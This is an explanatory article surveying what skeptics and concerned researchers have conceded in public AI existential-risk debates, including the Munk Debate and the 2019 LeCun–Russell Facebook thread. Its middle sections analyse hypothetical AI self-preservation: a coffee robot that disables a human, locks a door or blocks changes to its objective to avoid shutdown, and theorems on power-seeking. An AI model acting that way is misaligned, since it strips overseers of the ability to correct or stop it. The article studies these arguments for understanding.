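# What opponents in public AI risk debates have conceded, and what they still dispute

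## What do the debates dispute, and what counts as a concession?

The public debate over existential risk from artificial intelligence, which has run since the 2000s, is about whether advanced AI could destroy humanity or permanently deprive it of control over its future. Computer scientists, economists, philosophers and forecasters have argued about this before live audiences and in blog posts, chat logs and at least one Facebook thread. Skeptics think the risk is negligible or very small, while the concerned think it is large enough to act on now. People on each side have different reasons for their view, and two skeptics may agree on little else.

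### The terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an existential risk as a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, put this definition to the speakers at the 2023 Munk Debate, a staged debate in Toronto, according to Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a machine-made summary of the video. If people survived but machines permanently took over every important decision, that would count. A disaster that killed one person in a hundred might not, since the survivors could recover. Griffiths had defined the term more loosely in interviews before the event, as the end of human civilization or a setback from which it never regains its course. The Hub, a Canadian news site, published those interviews. Civilization could end without extinction, so a speaker who denies "existential" risk may be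 denying more or less depending on the definition.

People often express the risk as a number, known in slang as p(doom), which is their estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. These numbers are easily distorted when repeated. Karl von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, at first listed the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as putting existential risk at 10 to 50%. Bengio corrected him in the comments, explaining that the figure was for the arrival of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop.

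Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has no settled meaning. The most useful definition here comes from *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, by Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and colleagues (2025) in Asterisk. It defines strong AGI as AI that can learn, adapt and act on its own at least as well as top humans in virtually everything. Superintelligence goes further and means AI far more capable than humans in nearly all domains. Bostrom's 2014 definition, which McLaughlin College (2020) in Toronto quoted on the poster for its own debate, is an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in almost every area that matters.

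Alignment is the problem of making AI systems act in line with people's intentions and values. Misuse is harm done by people who deliberately use AI to cause it. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, put a case to Griffiths that shows the difference. In it, engineers have completely solved the technical problem, so a superintelligent system always obeys its owner, but the owner wants to kill as many people as possible. Tegmark said that the human would then be the unaligned one. He added that disaster could also happen without a disobedient machine or a murderous owner. Companies, armies and governments that keep humans in charge would lose out to rivals that hand decisions to AI, until humans control nothing and nobody needs them.

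### Five claims in a chain

The case for alarm, when its defenders spell it out, runs through five claims.

1. Powerful AI is possible.
2. It will come within a relevant time.
3. It could pursue harmful ends, or people could give it harmful ends.
4. Safeguards could fail.
5. Strong policy is therefore justified.

Each claim assumes the earlier ones, and a person can stop at any of them. Suppose an engineer, Maria, thinks nothing in physics forbids a machine that outperforms people at everything, and expects one within her children's lifetimes. She also accepts that it might end up with goals nobody wanted or be used by a criminal. She has granted three of the five claims, but she is still a skeptic. She has spent her career on aircraft, where engineers found the failures one by one and designed them out, and she expects the same here, so she rejects the fourth claim. She also rejects the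 fifth, because she sees no reason to slow down a useful technology over a danger that ordinary engineering will remove.

Some made-up numbers show why. Say she gives the first claim a probability of 95%, the second 60% if the first is true, and the third 50% if the first two are. She puts the chance that safeguards then fail badly enough to cause an existential catastrophe at 1%. Her p(doom) by this route is

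0.95 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.01 ≈ 0.003,

or about 0.3%. If an opponent now talks her into complete certainty that powerful AI is possible, the result barely changes: it goes from 0.29% to 0.30%. If he gets her from 1% to 20% on the safeguards, it jumps to 5.7%. A concession is therefore worth more at a link that the speaker had been holding shut than at one where she had already given nearly everything away.

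The fifth claim should not be multiplied with the others, because it depends on the downsides of a policy and on values, as well as on probabilities. Many people would consider a 0.3% chance of ending humanity an excellent reason for strong policy. To argue against such policy, Maria needs a separate argument, perhaps that restrictions would not work, or that they would cause too many deaths by delaying medicine. Someone can also think the risk is high and still oppose a particular restriction. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Munk AI debate*, put the chance of human extinction from AI within 50 years above 10%, but was weakly against a recently proposed ban on large training runs. He compared his position to thinking alcoholism is a big problem without wanting Prohibition back. He also complained that all four speakers in Toronto, and the moderator, kept switching from whether a risk exists to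 what governments should do about it.

Byrnes also objected to including the second claim, about timing, in the argument, because the Toronto motion named no date. He wrote that if astronomers found a giant meteor due to hit the Earth in 2123, nobody would dispute calling it an "existential threat". That is a fair point about the motion, but timing still belongs in the argument because how much anyone should do now depends on it, and because several skeptics rest most of their case on it.

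Skeptics dispute different claims in the chain. In Toronto, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute disputed the second claim, at least for the foreseeable future, while her debate partner Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accepted it but disputed the fourth. Tegmark's scenario of gradual replacement fits the chain less neatly, since no one in it needs to have a harmful goal. It depends mainly on the fourth claim, which concerns whether laws, customs and self-interest would keep people in charge.

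### The main records

Six records supply most of the evidence. They differ a good deal in form.

- **Late 2008.** The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued through a long series of blog posts about whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly, a process they called "foom". The posts, with the transcript of a 2011 rematch in person, are in Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*.
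- **2019.** LeCun posted on Facebook an article he had written with the neuroscientist Tony Zador, "Don't Fear the Terminator", and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Bengio and others took issue with it, or with each other, in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the thread, lightly tidied.
- **September to December 2021.** The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that Yudkowsky co-founded, published chat logs, left deliberately raw, on how hard alignment is and how suddenly powerful AI might arrive. *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* lists Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Richard Ngo, Ajeya Cotra, Rohin Shah and Carl Shulman among the participants, so this was mostly a quarrel within the concerned camp.
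- **22 June 2023.** At the Munk Debate, Bengio and Tegmark defended the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and LeCun and Mitchell opposed it. Each speaker had a six-minute opening, a rebuttal and a closing statement, with about 40 minutes of open discussion in between.
- **April and May 2023.** The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict, brought together 11 skeptics and 11 concerned participants who disagreed strongly about the risk by 2100, and had them argue it out in a structured collaboration. Rosenberg (2025), in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, took the work into the journal *Risk Analysis*.
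- **12 November 2025.** The authors of *AI 2027*, who expect AI to transform the world within a decade, and of *AI as Normal Technology*, who expect gradual change like that from electricity, published a joint written statement of what they agree on.

### Three things that look like concessions

A concession is a claim that a debater accepts on the record as true and that helps the other side's case. Many statements in debate transcripts sound like concessions but don't meet this definition.

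The most common statement mistaken for a concession is a premise granted for the sake of argument. In the Facebook thread, Russell had described a robot that disables a human so it can fetch coffee without interruption. Zador answered that "if you posit an omnipotent robot", destroying humanity might be a possible solution. He immediately added that a robot short of omnipotence would face retaliation, and that an omnipotent one would have endless other ways to protect itself. His answer looks like a large admission only when the first part is quoted alone. A conditional statement like this counts as a concession if the speaker would still endorse it with the "if" removed, and Zador would not.

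Some statements pass this test only in part. LeCun told Griffiths that if scaling up current language models led to human-level intelligence, the resulting systems would be "intrinsically unsafe". That claim is hypothetical, because he does not believe scaling will get there. But in the same answer he called the chatbots of the time intrinsically unsafe without any condition, so that part is his own view.

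A second kind of false concession is a position the speaker has always held. After the Hanson–Yudkowsky exchange appeared as a book, a blogger at Econlib (2013) who mostly sided with Hanson was surprised to find him "so willing to grant the plausibility of superintelligence in the first place". Hanson later wrote that he had always found it plausible that machines would eventually be better than people at pretty much every mental task. He disagreed with Yudkowsky about whether a single project could race ahead of the whole world in a matter of weeks. An earlier, dated statement can expose this kind of false concession. For Mitchell, CHAI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021) records an earlier debate with Russell, in February 2021, on whether the quest for true AI is one of the great existential risks. That was more than two years before Toronto. A view that she expressed in both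 debates is common ground, not a concession, though it is still useful to identify because the two sides can stop arguing over it.

The hardest false concession to spot is a rephrasing. Late in the Facebook thread, Zador allowed that "killer robots" might serve as a metaphor for all the scary scenarios that could follow from a powerful new technology. But he had just listed the kind of consequences he had in mind, such as weaker memories after the invention of books and obesity after cheap food, and he still thought the robots a distraction from more serious issues. A statement is a concession if opponents can use it as a premise they did not have before. The metaphor gave Russell no such premise, but in the same comment Zador agreed that value alignment is important and "not a solved problem". That is a real concession, though it did not change Zador's conclusion. It bears on the fourth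 claim, because someone who expects safeguards to hold has to say what they will consist of.

So a debater can concede without changing sides, and most of the concessions on record are of this sort.

### What the record cannot show

Speakers in a public debate are trying to win. The Munk Debate scores them by how far they move the audience, and Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) gave the win to LeCun and Mitchell on a swing of three points. (The voting system broke down on the night and the organisers collected the second vote by email, so the swing may be noise.) Under those rules an honest concession hurts a speaker's chances of winning, so the concessions that do occur are stronger evidence of what the speaker believes. The rules also make silence hard to interpret, because a speaker who never mentions a point may reject it or may have lacked the time to address it in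 six minutes.

Private views may also differ from public ones. Von Wendt, who calls himself heavily biased towards the concerned, wondered whether LeCun's optimism was his true belief or came with his job at Meta. Mitchell was suspicious of the warnings instead, remarking in her interview with Griffiths that it is "great marketing" to say your AI system is powerful enough to destroy humanity. A transcript can't settle either suspicion. Byrnes assumed that all four speakers mostly meant what they said, and added that people could call him naive. His assumption is a sensible working rule, mainly because without it each side could dismiss any statement it finds inconvenient.

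How much to rely on a record's exact wording depends on its form. A remark typed quickly into a chat may be candid but badly put. The 2025 joint statement was written much more carefully. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist from neither team, wrote the first draft after talking with the others, and they rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented their views. Its sentences are deliberate commitments, but five people had to accept each one, which tends to favour mild statements.

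The Toronto interviews fall somewhere in between. Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* presents them as a chance to hear how each speaker meant to argue, and Griffiths ended each one by asking which opposing argument the speaker found most credible. No vote depended on the answer, so this is about as direct an invitation to concede as the record contains. The question was slightly leading for three of the speakers, because Griffiths suggested possible answers: a bad actor or a surprise breakthrough for Mitchell, progress on alignment for Tegmark, and regulation for Bengio. He left it open for LeCun.

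## Did skeptics accept that an intelligent machine could have harmful goals?

LeCun, Zador and the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker all accepted that great intelligence doesn't bring good goals with it, while Mitchell denied this. But the three had believed it all along, and it reassured them because it also means that intelligence doesn't bring bad goals. The dispute is over the third claim in the chain, that AI could pursue harmful ends. Defenders of that claim mostly base it on two ideas, one about which goals a machine could have and the other about what it would do to reach them.

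### Two theses about goals

At a conference in 2008, the roboticist Ron Arkin ended a talk on the ethics of military robots by supposing that some listeners wished he were discussing chess machines. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro responded in his own talk that even a chess robot could do harm, because unless its designers were very careful it would resist anyone who tried to turn it off (Self-Aware Systems, *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives*, 2009). Omohundro (2016) summarized the reasoning in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*. A machine whose goal is to play good chess plays no chess when it is off, so it should try to stay on. He had expected people to ask how to design such systems safely, but some stood up in his lectures, red in the face, and screamed.

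Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and said they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted". LeCun's whole answer would later depend on that qualification.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named both ideas. His orthogonality thesis is that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be, meaning the goal it pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. On that definition, a highly intelligent machine could have counting the grains of sand on Boracay as its only final goal. Bostrom found support in David Hume's view that beliefs don't move anyone to act without some desire, but his thesis doesn't depend on Hume being right. Even if moral truths would motivate a fully rational being, a machine might plan very well while lacking whatever faculty responds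 to them.

The thesis is about what is logically possible. Bostrom added in a footnote that it doesn't imply engineers could easily give a superintelligent machine any goal they liked. He did think a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to build in than anything resembling human values.

His second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that some intermediate goals help with many final goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He discussed survival, keeping one's present goals, thinking better, improving technology and acquiring resources. Even a machine with a modest final goal could keep acquiring resources. If it wanted exactly 32 paperclips, it could make them and then gather more resources to check repeatedly that there were 32, if it had nothing better to do.

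Together, the theses describe how a machine could become dangerous without malice. They don't show how likely this is, because neither is about which goals engineers will actually produce, and most later arguments have been about that question.

### The coffee robot

LeCun and Zador's 2019 article in Scientific American, *Don't Fear the Terminator*, relies on an idea very close to orthogonality. They wrote that intelligence supplies the means to a goal and never the goal itself, so it "can serve whatever goals we set for it". They argued that humans happen to combine intelligence with a drive to dominate because they evolved as competitive primates, whereas AI didn't evolve and so doesn't need a survival instinct. They also thought dominance in animals had more to do with testosterone than with brains.

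The first commenter on LeCun's Facebook post, Elliot Olds, answered that people who worry about AI don't assume any such instinct. They think survival and power are useful for almost any goal. Russell then gave an example using a coffee-fetching robot, which he had described before in Scientific American as disabling its own off switch. This time he put the robot in a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions and collects rewards. The robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee, a human nearby might switch it off, and it has a button that switches off the human. However small the risk of being switched off, the robot's best plan includes pressing the button. Russell called this "a simple mathematical observation".

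Bengio asked LeCun for his response, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* has the five points he gave.

1. The robot's reason to preserve itself disappears once it has delivered the coffee, and then anyone can turn it off.
2. Only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a super-intelligent machine an open-ended objective with no safeguard terms.
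3. Competent designers would also include a way to add terms later, when the machine misbehaves in a way they hadn't foreseen. Education and laws do this for people.
4. Even the smartest machine is open to physical attack. A virus is far less intelligent than a person and can still kill one.
5. A second machine, built only to neutralise the first, would win every time if it had similar computing power. (Defensive AI of this kind comes up again in arguments about misuse.)

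Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for delivering coffee, and there is a 5% chance that the human switches it off on the way. If it leaves the human alone, its expected reward is 0.95. If it disables the human first, delivery is certain and its expected reward is 1, so it disables the human. It would do the same if the risk of being switched off were 0.1%.

A safeguard that adds a penalty *c* for disabling the human reduces the value of the violent plan to 1 − *c*, which is less than 0.95 whenever *c* is above 0.05. With a penalty of 0.1, the violent plan is worth 0.90, so the robot leaves the human alone. LeCun is right about this case, because one small penalty is enough to prevent the harm.

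The penalty covers only the act that the designer thought of. Suppose the robot can also lock the kitchen door, so that the human can't reach the switch. That plan carries no penalty and is worth 1, so the robot locks the door. The designer can add a penalty for locking doors, and then one for misleading the human about where the robot is. Each repair will work, but someone has to foresee every such act and make its penalty large enough. The penalty needed also changes with the circumstances. If the chance of a switch-off rises to 30%, the penalty has to exceed 0.30, so the old figure of 0.1 is too small. This was Russell's side of the argument. Another commenter, Richard Mallah, made a more practical case, saying that there are too many caveats to write into an objective one by one, and that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before it is sufficiently safe.

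LeCun's third point, about adding terms later, is a natural solution, and it works as long as the robot lets people make the change. But if a new term would lower the robot's expected reward from 1 to 0.9, as measured by its present objective, the robot has a reason to prevent the change, since allowing it would lose 0.1. This is Bostrom's point about agents keeping their goals, and LeCun doesn't address it directly in any of his five replies.

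### Is killing ever the best plan?

Zador instead questioned whether switching off the human was the optimal solution. People might retaliate, and they might also build "protector robots" to guard against the others. The same calculation can account for his objection. If attacking the human brings a risk *r* that the coffee never arrives, the attack is worth 1 − *r* and is the better plan only when *r* is below 5%. Zador thought the risk would be far higher for a real robot considering violence. He compared the murderous plan to solving X + Y = 4 with X = 642 and Y = −638, which is correct but unlikely to be anyone's first answer.

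Russell replied that he had only described the best plan in the MDP as he defined it, and that Zador was changing the assumptions and then objecting to the result. Russell was right on that narrow point. His example shows that a machine can have a reason to attack someone without hatred or lust for power, which the article had seemed to rule out. But it doesn't show how often that reason would outweigh the reasons not to attack in the real world, which Zador was asking about.

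Zador argued that killing would rarely be the best plan for an all-powerful robot trying to protect itself. As a nonviolent alternative, he suggested it could put an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. Russell pointed out that a robot nobody can ever switch off is one of the outcomes he was trying to avoid. This seriously weakens Zador's case, because his alternative is another way to lose control of the machine.

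LeCun compared Russell's warning to saying that cars without brakes will kill people, which is true, but he saw no reason why anyone would leave out the brakes. Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher, also found it odd to imagine a capable robot with no values to constrain it, though she called value alignment a research challenge. Russell answered that people build such machines "all the time". He said the usual method in AI was to fix an objective in advance and then optimise it, as in social media systems that maximise clicks. LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell thought this proved his point, since the company had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system. LeCun thought it unremarkable, because people noticed the bad effects and corrected them. The episode supports both men, since good engineers did choose a bad objective and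 were able to replace it. However, the system had no means of stopping them.

Bengio summarized the disagreement as being about whether people can handle value misalignment. He thought it reasonable to expect that they would in the future, but not clear that they could "for sure". He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of fixing the problem, while Russell was unwilling to take an existential risk at those odds. The figure was Bengio's guess, and neither LeCun nor Zador adopted it.

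### What LeCun and Zador granted

LeCun accepted that a bad objective without safeguards could lead to dangerous behaviour, but denied that competent people would build such a machine. He wrote of instrumental convergence, "It's not that I don't understand it", but thought it would matter only in a "fantasy world" where people were clever enough to build super-intelligent machines and foolish enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He also thought that instrumental subgoals drive behaviour much more weakly than built-in objectives do. That may be true of animals, but it makes no difference in the coffee example, because the robot takes whichever plan scores higher, however small the margin.

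LeCun made his more valuable concession near the end of the thread, where he listed what "perhaps we agree on". He wrote that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so objectives must be updatable and people must update them whenever bad effects emerge. He added that there should be an easy way to train minor aspects of an objective through interaction, much as people educate children. The point about prediction matters most because it is Russell's own premise that the designer can't foresee and penalize every harmful act. Once LeCun accepted it, he could no longer rely on a well-chosen list of safeguard terms alone, and his case came to depend on people being able to correct the machine in time. He said they still disagreed about the risk of inadvertently building systems powerful enough to threaten everyone, with badly designed and "(somehow) un-modifiable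 objectives".

Zador granted that value alignment is important and unsolved, which helped Russell in a similar way. But Zador still thought that scenarios in which killing all humans is the optimal strategy were vanishingly rare.

LeCun still denied that there was a high risk of building an existential threat by accident, since such threats "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell replied that nobody designed climate change, which many people consider an existential or near-existential threat. LeCun also argued that essentially no AI system of the time was autonomous, because engineers trained a system in advance and it then carried out its task without consulting any objective. Until somebody had the beginnings of a design for an autonomous machine, he wrote, they were "arguing about the sex of angels". He later proposed such a design himself and said it would be safe. His point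 about autonomy fairly described most systems in 2019, but it doesn't answer Russell's argument, which was about what happens if engineers keep the same general plan and the machines get better at carrying it out.

### Pinker and the single goal

Pinker had accepted orthogonality in print before the Facebook exchange. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, a 2018 extract from his book *Enlightenment Now*, he wrote that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence", and that being smart is not the same as wanting something. He added that a designed machine could as easily resemble the shmoos of Al Capp's comic strip, who happily barbecue themselves for people to eat. In a 2020 conversation with Russell, published by the Future of Life Institute as *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat*, he referred to the thesis by name and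 called it a "fancy-schmancy" term for Hume's distinction between goals and intelligence.

So he accepted that the thesis is both coherent and true, but this wasn't a concession, because both sides agreed on it. Like LeCun and Zador, he used it to argue that nobody should expect an intelligent machine to want power.

Pinker made much the same point to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. In an essay that Aaronson published on his blog in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022), Pinker wrote that a goal is neither intelligent nor unintelligent and has to come from outside the system. The two disagreed mainly over whether "superintelligence" means anything, and hardly argued about goals. In the follow-up, *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Pinker compared superintelligence to Superman's powers, which anyone can define and would recognise but which correspond to nothing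 real. With Aaronson, he was therefore mainly disputing the first claim in the chain.

In his exchange with Russell, he also rejected instrumental convergence, calling it fallacious to think that any intelligent system must protect itself to achieve its goal. He pointed out that his iPhone does nothing to stop him from dropping it in a toilet, and that a bee dies when it stings because evolution programmed it to protect the colony. Both examples are sound, but they rebut a stronger claim than Bostrom's. Bostrom argued only that many agents in many situations would try to survive because survival would serve their goals. The bee's death serves its goal, and a coffee robot would also sacrifice itself if that were the surest way to deliver the coffee.

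Pinker came closest to a concession when he agreed that a super-optimizer with a single goal "would be [a] menace", but he immediately withdrew most of it by adding that such a machine would be "self-evidently unintelligent". This is hard to reconcile with his view that goals are neither intelligent nor unintelligent, which implies that a machine can't be stupid merely because it has only one. Perhaps he meant that its builders would be stupid, as LeCun argues. Or he may have meant, as he wrote in 2018, that intelligence includes balancing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker intends.

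Russell told Pinker that the number of goals was irrelevant. A thousand goals still add up to one ranking of possible futures, and the people who write the list will leave something out. People listing human values don't include the colour of the sky, because nobody is proposing to change it, but plenty of them would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes. An optimiser will often push whatever is missing to an extreme, since that leaves more room to improve what is on the list. Pinker allowed that "perhaps" he had overestimated the common sense of the AI community, but he still thought that ordinary testing would catch such absurdities. Russell doubted this, saying that Intel had tested its Pentium chip on billions of multiplications and still missed a bug in the multiplication circuitry.

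### Mitchell's objection from common sense

Mitchell is the skeptic in this group who rejected orthogonality itself. Russell had imagined a climate-control system that restores carbon dioxide to pre-industrial levels by reducing the human population to zero. In Toronto, Mitchell called a similar example "the fallacy of dumb superintelligence", a phrase the writer Richard Loosemore was using by 2012. She argued that a machine smarter than humans in all respects would understand why they asked it to fix the climate.

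The standard reply is that understanding a wish is different from wanting to fulfil it. *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence*, a response to her opening statement, makes this point. So did Byrnes, who divided common sense into knowledge, such as knowing that mice are smaller than elephants, and motivation, such as being moved by the thought that it's bad to murder a friend and take his things. Some human sociopaths have plenty of the knowledge, and even know what other people consider wrong, but don't care about it. In the coffee example, the robot may know that the human would object to the locked door, but this won't change what it does unless the objection counts in its reward.

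Well before Toronto, Mitchell (2019) argued in *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* that human intelligence is a tightly integrated system whose emotions, desires and sense of self can't easily be separated from the rest. A generally intelligent machine would develop its goals along with its other abilities, by living in human society, and common sense, values and social judgment would temper how it pursued them. Without those, she wrote, general intelligence "cannot exist", though she admitted that she couldn't prove it. Her argument implies that nobody could build the machine described in the reply, one that fully understands people but has none of their values.

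She returned to the subject in a 2022 Quanta Magazine column, *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, which quotes Bostrom's thesis in full. She wrote that nothing in current psychology or neuroscience supports the idea of a superintelligence that waits for humans to insert its goals. She also wrote that anyone who believes intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, that people could insert any goal, and that the machine would do anything to achieve it will reach Russell's conclusion. She granted these premises for the sake of argument and accepted that the conclusion follows, but she rejected their picture of intelligence.

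Her evidence is about human beings and Bostrom's thesis is about all possible minds, so to some extent both could be right. A brilliant machine whose only goal is to count grains of sand might be possible in principle, even if no actual research programme would ever produce one. Her argument is strongest against Bostrom's further suggestion that such a machine would be the easier kind to build. It gives less reason to think that the goals a machine grew up with would be good. Humans get the social upbringing she describes, and some of them still become tyrants. Yuri Barzov, a commenter in the Facebook thread, had made the same point when he wrote that cute human kids can grow up into criminals.

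*The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* concedes in its title that Mitchell's objection is partly right. Early alignment researchers feared that a machine might improve itself so suddenly that people would have to set its goals before it had learned anything, and its later understanding of human wishes would come too late to help. Neural networks have learned more gradually, at least below the human level. Developers can therefore pause training once a model partly understands what people mean, and use that understanding to specify its goals. Training a chatbot on human ratings of its answers is one example, because the model extends a limited set of judgments to many cases that nobody rated. On this view, Mitchell was right that understanding helps, but wrong if she thought it was enough by itself. The paper describes the resulting alignment as loose and leaves open whether it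 would survive further learning.

### What the theorems prove

In the summer of 2019, Alex Turner, then a young researcher, was trying to prove instrumental convergence mathematically. The Facebook argument broke out before he had finished. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proved that in Markov decision processes with certain symmetries, the best course of action for most reward functions keeps options open, which often means staying switched on.

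Suppose, for example, that a robot can end up in one of four situations. If it lets someone switch it off, it gets the first, and if it stays on, it can choose among the other three. If we assign each situation a random value, any of the four is equally likely to be the most valuable, so there is a 3 in 4 chance that the robot can reach the best one only by staying on. This is true even though nobody has given the robot a survival instinct, because it has more options while it is running. With 99 situations open to it instead of three, the chance would be 99 in 100.

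In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli then extended the result to many decision-makers that don't act optimally, as long as changing some parameter, such as the goal, can redirect them towards different outcomes. Power here means, roughly, how well an agent can do on average from a given position when its goal is random. The tendency to seek it has exceptions. An appendix to the long version of the original paper, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), has a case in which one move leads to more power than another (a score of 3/4 against 2/3) but is less often the best move.

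Turner later called the Facebook exchange "really, really confused". He often agreed with Russell and Bengio, but he thought everyone had missed the right question, which was how likely it is that seeking power is the best plan, given an environment and one's beliefs about the goals a machine might have. He also thought LeCun and Zador's article made at least one good point, that people choose the machine's objective and so need not choose one that rewards seeking power.

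That question points to the main limit of his own theorems. The 3 in 4 depends on drawing the robot's values at random, and engineers don't choose goals that way. Nearly all possible goals could favour staying on even if nearly all the goals engineers actually give machines don't. Turner later decided that optimal policies were a misleading way to think about alignment. He argued that reward in training shapes a system's behaviour bit by bit and needn't become the system's goal.

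The philosopher Thorstad raised similar doubts in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, which asks what several such theorems, including both of Turner's, imply about whether AI may soon pose an existential risk. As the title suggests, his conclusion was broadly skeptical. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, makes an older objection to Omohundro's chess robot. It argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the space of moves it searches, so extra computing power would never lead it to protect itself from being unplugged. This is convincing for chess programs, but much less so for a robot whose model of the world includes its own off switch. The post does go on to raise the case of programs with a wider search space.

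Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t* rejects instrumental convergence more flatly, on the grounds that properly designed AI has conditional goals under outside control and so needn't develop ambitions of its own. That argument depends mostly on the AI being properly designed, as LeCun's depended on safeguards. Turner's theorems can't establish whether designers will succeed, and people who study the misbehaviour of current models disagree about how to interpret it.

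## Did skeptics accept that the probability of catastrophe is above zero?

LeCun and Mitchell both stopped short of calling an AI catastrophe impossible. This was a small concession, because a risk of one in a billion is also above zero, and few people would call any future event impossible. The more important questions are how high each skeptic put the risk and whether they thought such a number should affect what governments do.

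### The exchange in Toronto

Tegmark treated the Munk motion as a question of whether the risk was above zero. He told the audience that he and Bengio were "just arguing that the risk is not zero percent", and he closed by saying that even a small chance of disaster was reason enough to vote for the motion. This was clever, since nobody can prove that something will never happen, but it left the motion with almost no content. By that standard, every large physics experiment is also an existential threat, because its chance of ending humanity isn't exactly zero either.

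LeCun replied that the scenarios sounded like film plots and were impossible to disprove, but he called the risk "negligible". He expected engineers to start with systems about as smart as a mouse and check that each one behaved properly before building a smarter one. Bengio answered with a version of Bertrand Russell's teapot, an imaginary teapot orbiting the Sun, too small for any telescope to see. Russell used it to show that people needn't believe a claim just because they can't disprove it. Bengio said that nobody had evidence of a teapot between Jupiter and Saturn, whereas there was clear evidence that AI systems kept getting more intelligent. That evidence is a good reason to treat AI differently from the teapot, though it doesn't show how large the risk is.

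Later in the discussion, a speaker went slightly further and said that nobody could claim the risk was zero, but that the probability was quite low. Video Highlight's machine-made summary paraphrases this remark without naming the speaker. It was probably Mitchell, because in the same passage the speaker complains that talk of extinction draws attention away from disinformation and bias, which was her theme all evening. The remark is weak evidence because it is paraphrased and the speaker is uncertain, and "quite low" might mean 1% or one in a million.

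Among the skeptics, LeCun came closest to giving a number. According to von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, LeCun compared the risk to that of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million. Mitchell declined to give a figure. Von Wendt, who disagreed with the skeptics, thought hers would obviously have been even lower, but this was a guess.

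### LeCun's comparisons

On 13 June 2023, nine days before the debate, LeCun told a press event in Paris that the idea of AI as a grave threat to humanity was "preposterously ridiculous". He also said there was "no question" that machines would eventually outsmart people, according to Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*. When the Wall Street Journal asked him in 2024 whether AI would become smart enough to threaten humanity, he said this was "complete B.S.", TechSpot reported. In September 2026, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* quoted an undated remark in which he said that any estimate of p(doom) is a wild guess, but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

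LeCun's comparison with nuclear holocaust, which many people actually fear, sets an upper limit on the risk but no lower one, so it doesn't show that he was slowly retreating from his earlier ridicule. If someone puts the chance of a nuclear holocaust this century at 1%, "a lot less likely" could mean 0.1%, which is 100,000 times the asteroid figure, or it could mean the asteroid figure itself. Both the "B.S." remark and the nuclear comparison are compatible with what he said in Toronto.

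On 1 October 2026 Fortune published an interview with LeCun under the headline *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). Someone can have no concern about an event and still think it possible, as most people do with asteroid strikes. Taylor described a survey of 119 chief executives that did not separate concern from probability. In the survey, 42% said that AI had the potential to destroy humanity within five to ten years, and the other 58% said that this could never happen and that they were "not worried". An executive who thought the chance was one in a million had no obvious answer to pick.

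### Three meanings of "not zero"

Someone who says that the risk isn't zero may only mean that nobody can rule out anything about the future. Mitchell's clearest statement was of this kind. Before the debate, she told Griffiths that "you never know what's going to happen far in the future", and that she couldn't say what AI would be like in 500 years, any more than people 500 years ago could have discussed such a thing. She immediately added that the systems of the day had no desires or agency of their own (The Hub). Her remark about the far future isn't a concession, because she could have said it about any technology and so her opponents couldn't build an argument on it.

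Others mean that the risk is small but deserves some preparation. LeCun is one of them, although he calls the risk "negligible". In his interview with Griffiths he called making AI safe "a difficult, arduous engineering project", so his low estimate assumes that somebody does the work. Airline passengers can reasonably ignore the chance that an engine will explode only because the engine's designers work to prevent it. On this reading, LeCun's estimate doesn't justify skipping the engineering.

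Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI hype, is harder to classify. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, wrote that AI was already causing harm and carried many real risks, but told readers not to worry that humans might be gone in five years. He was rejecting extinction on that timeline, which is compatible with thinking it possible later. The computer scientist Andrew Ng's best-known line on the subject, which appears undated in a collection of quotations by Improve the News, is also mostly about timing. He likened worrying about AI today to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Mars could become overpopulated one day, so he was calling the worry premature without ruling out the eventual danger.

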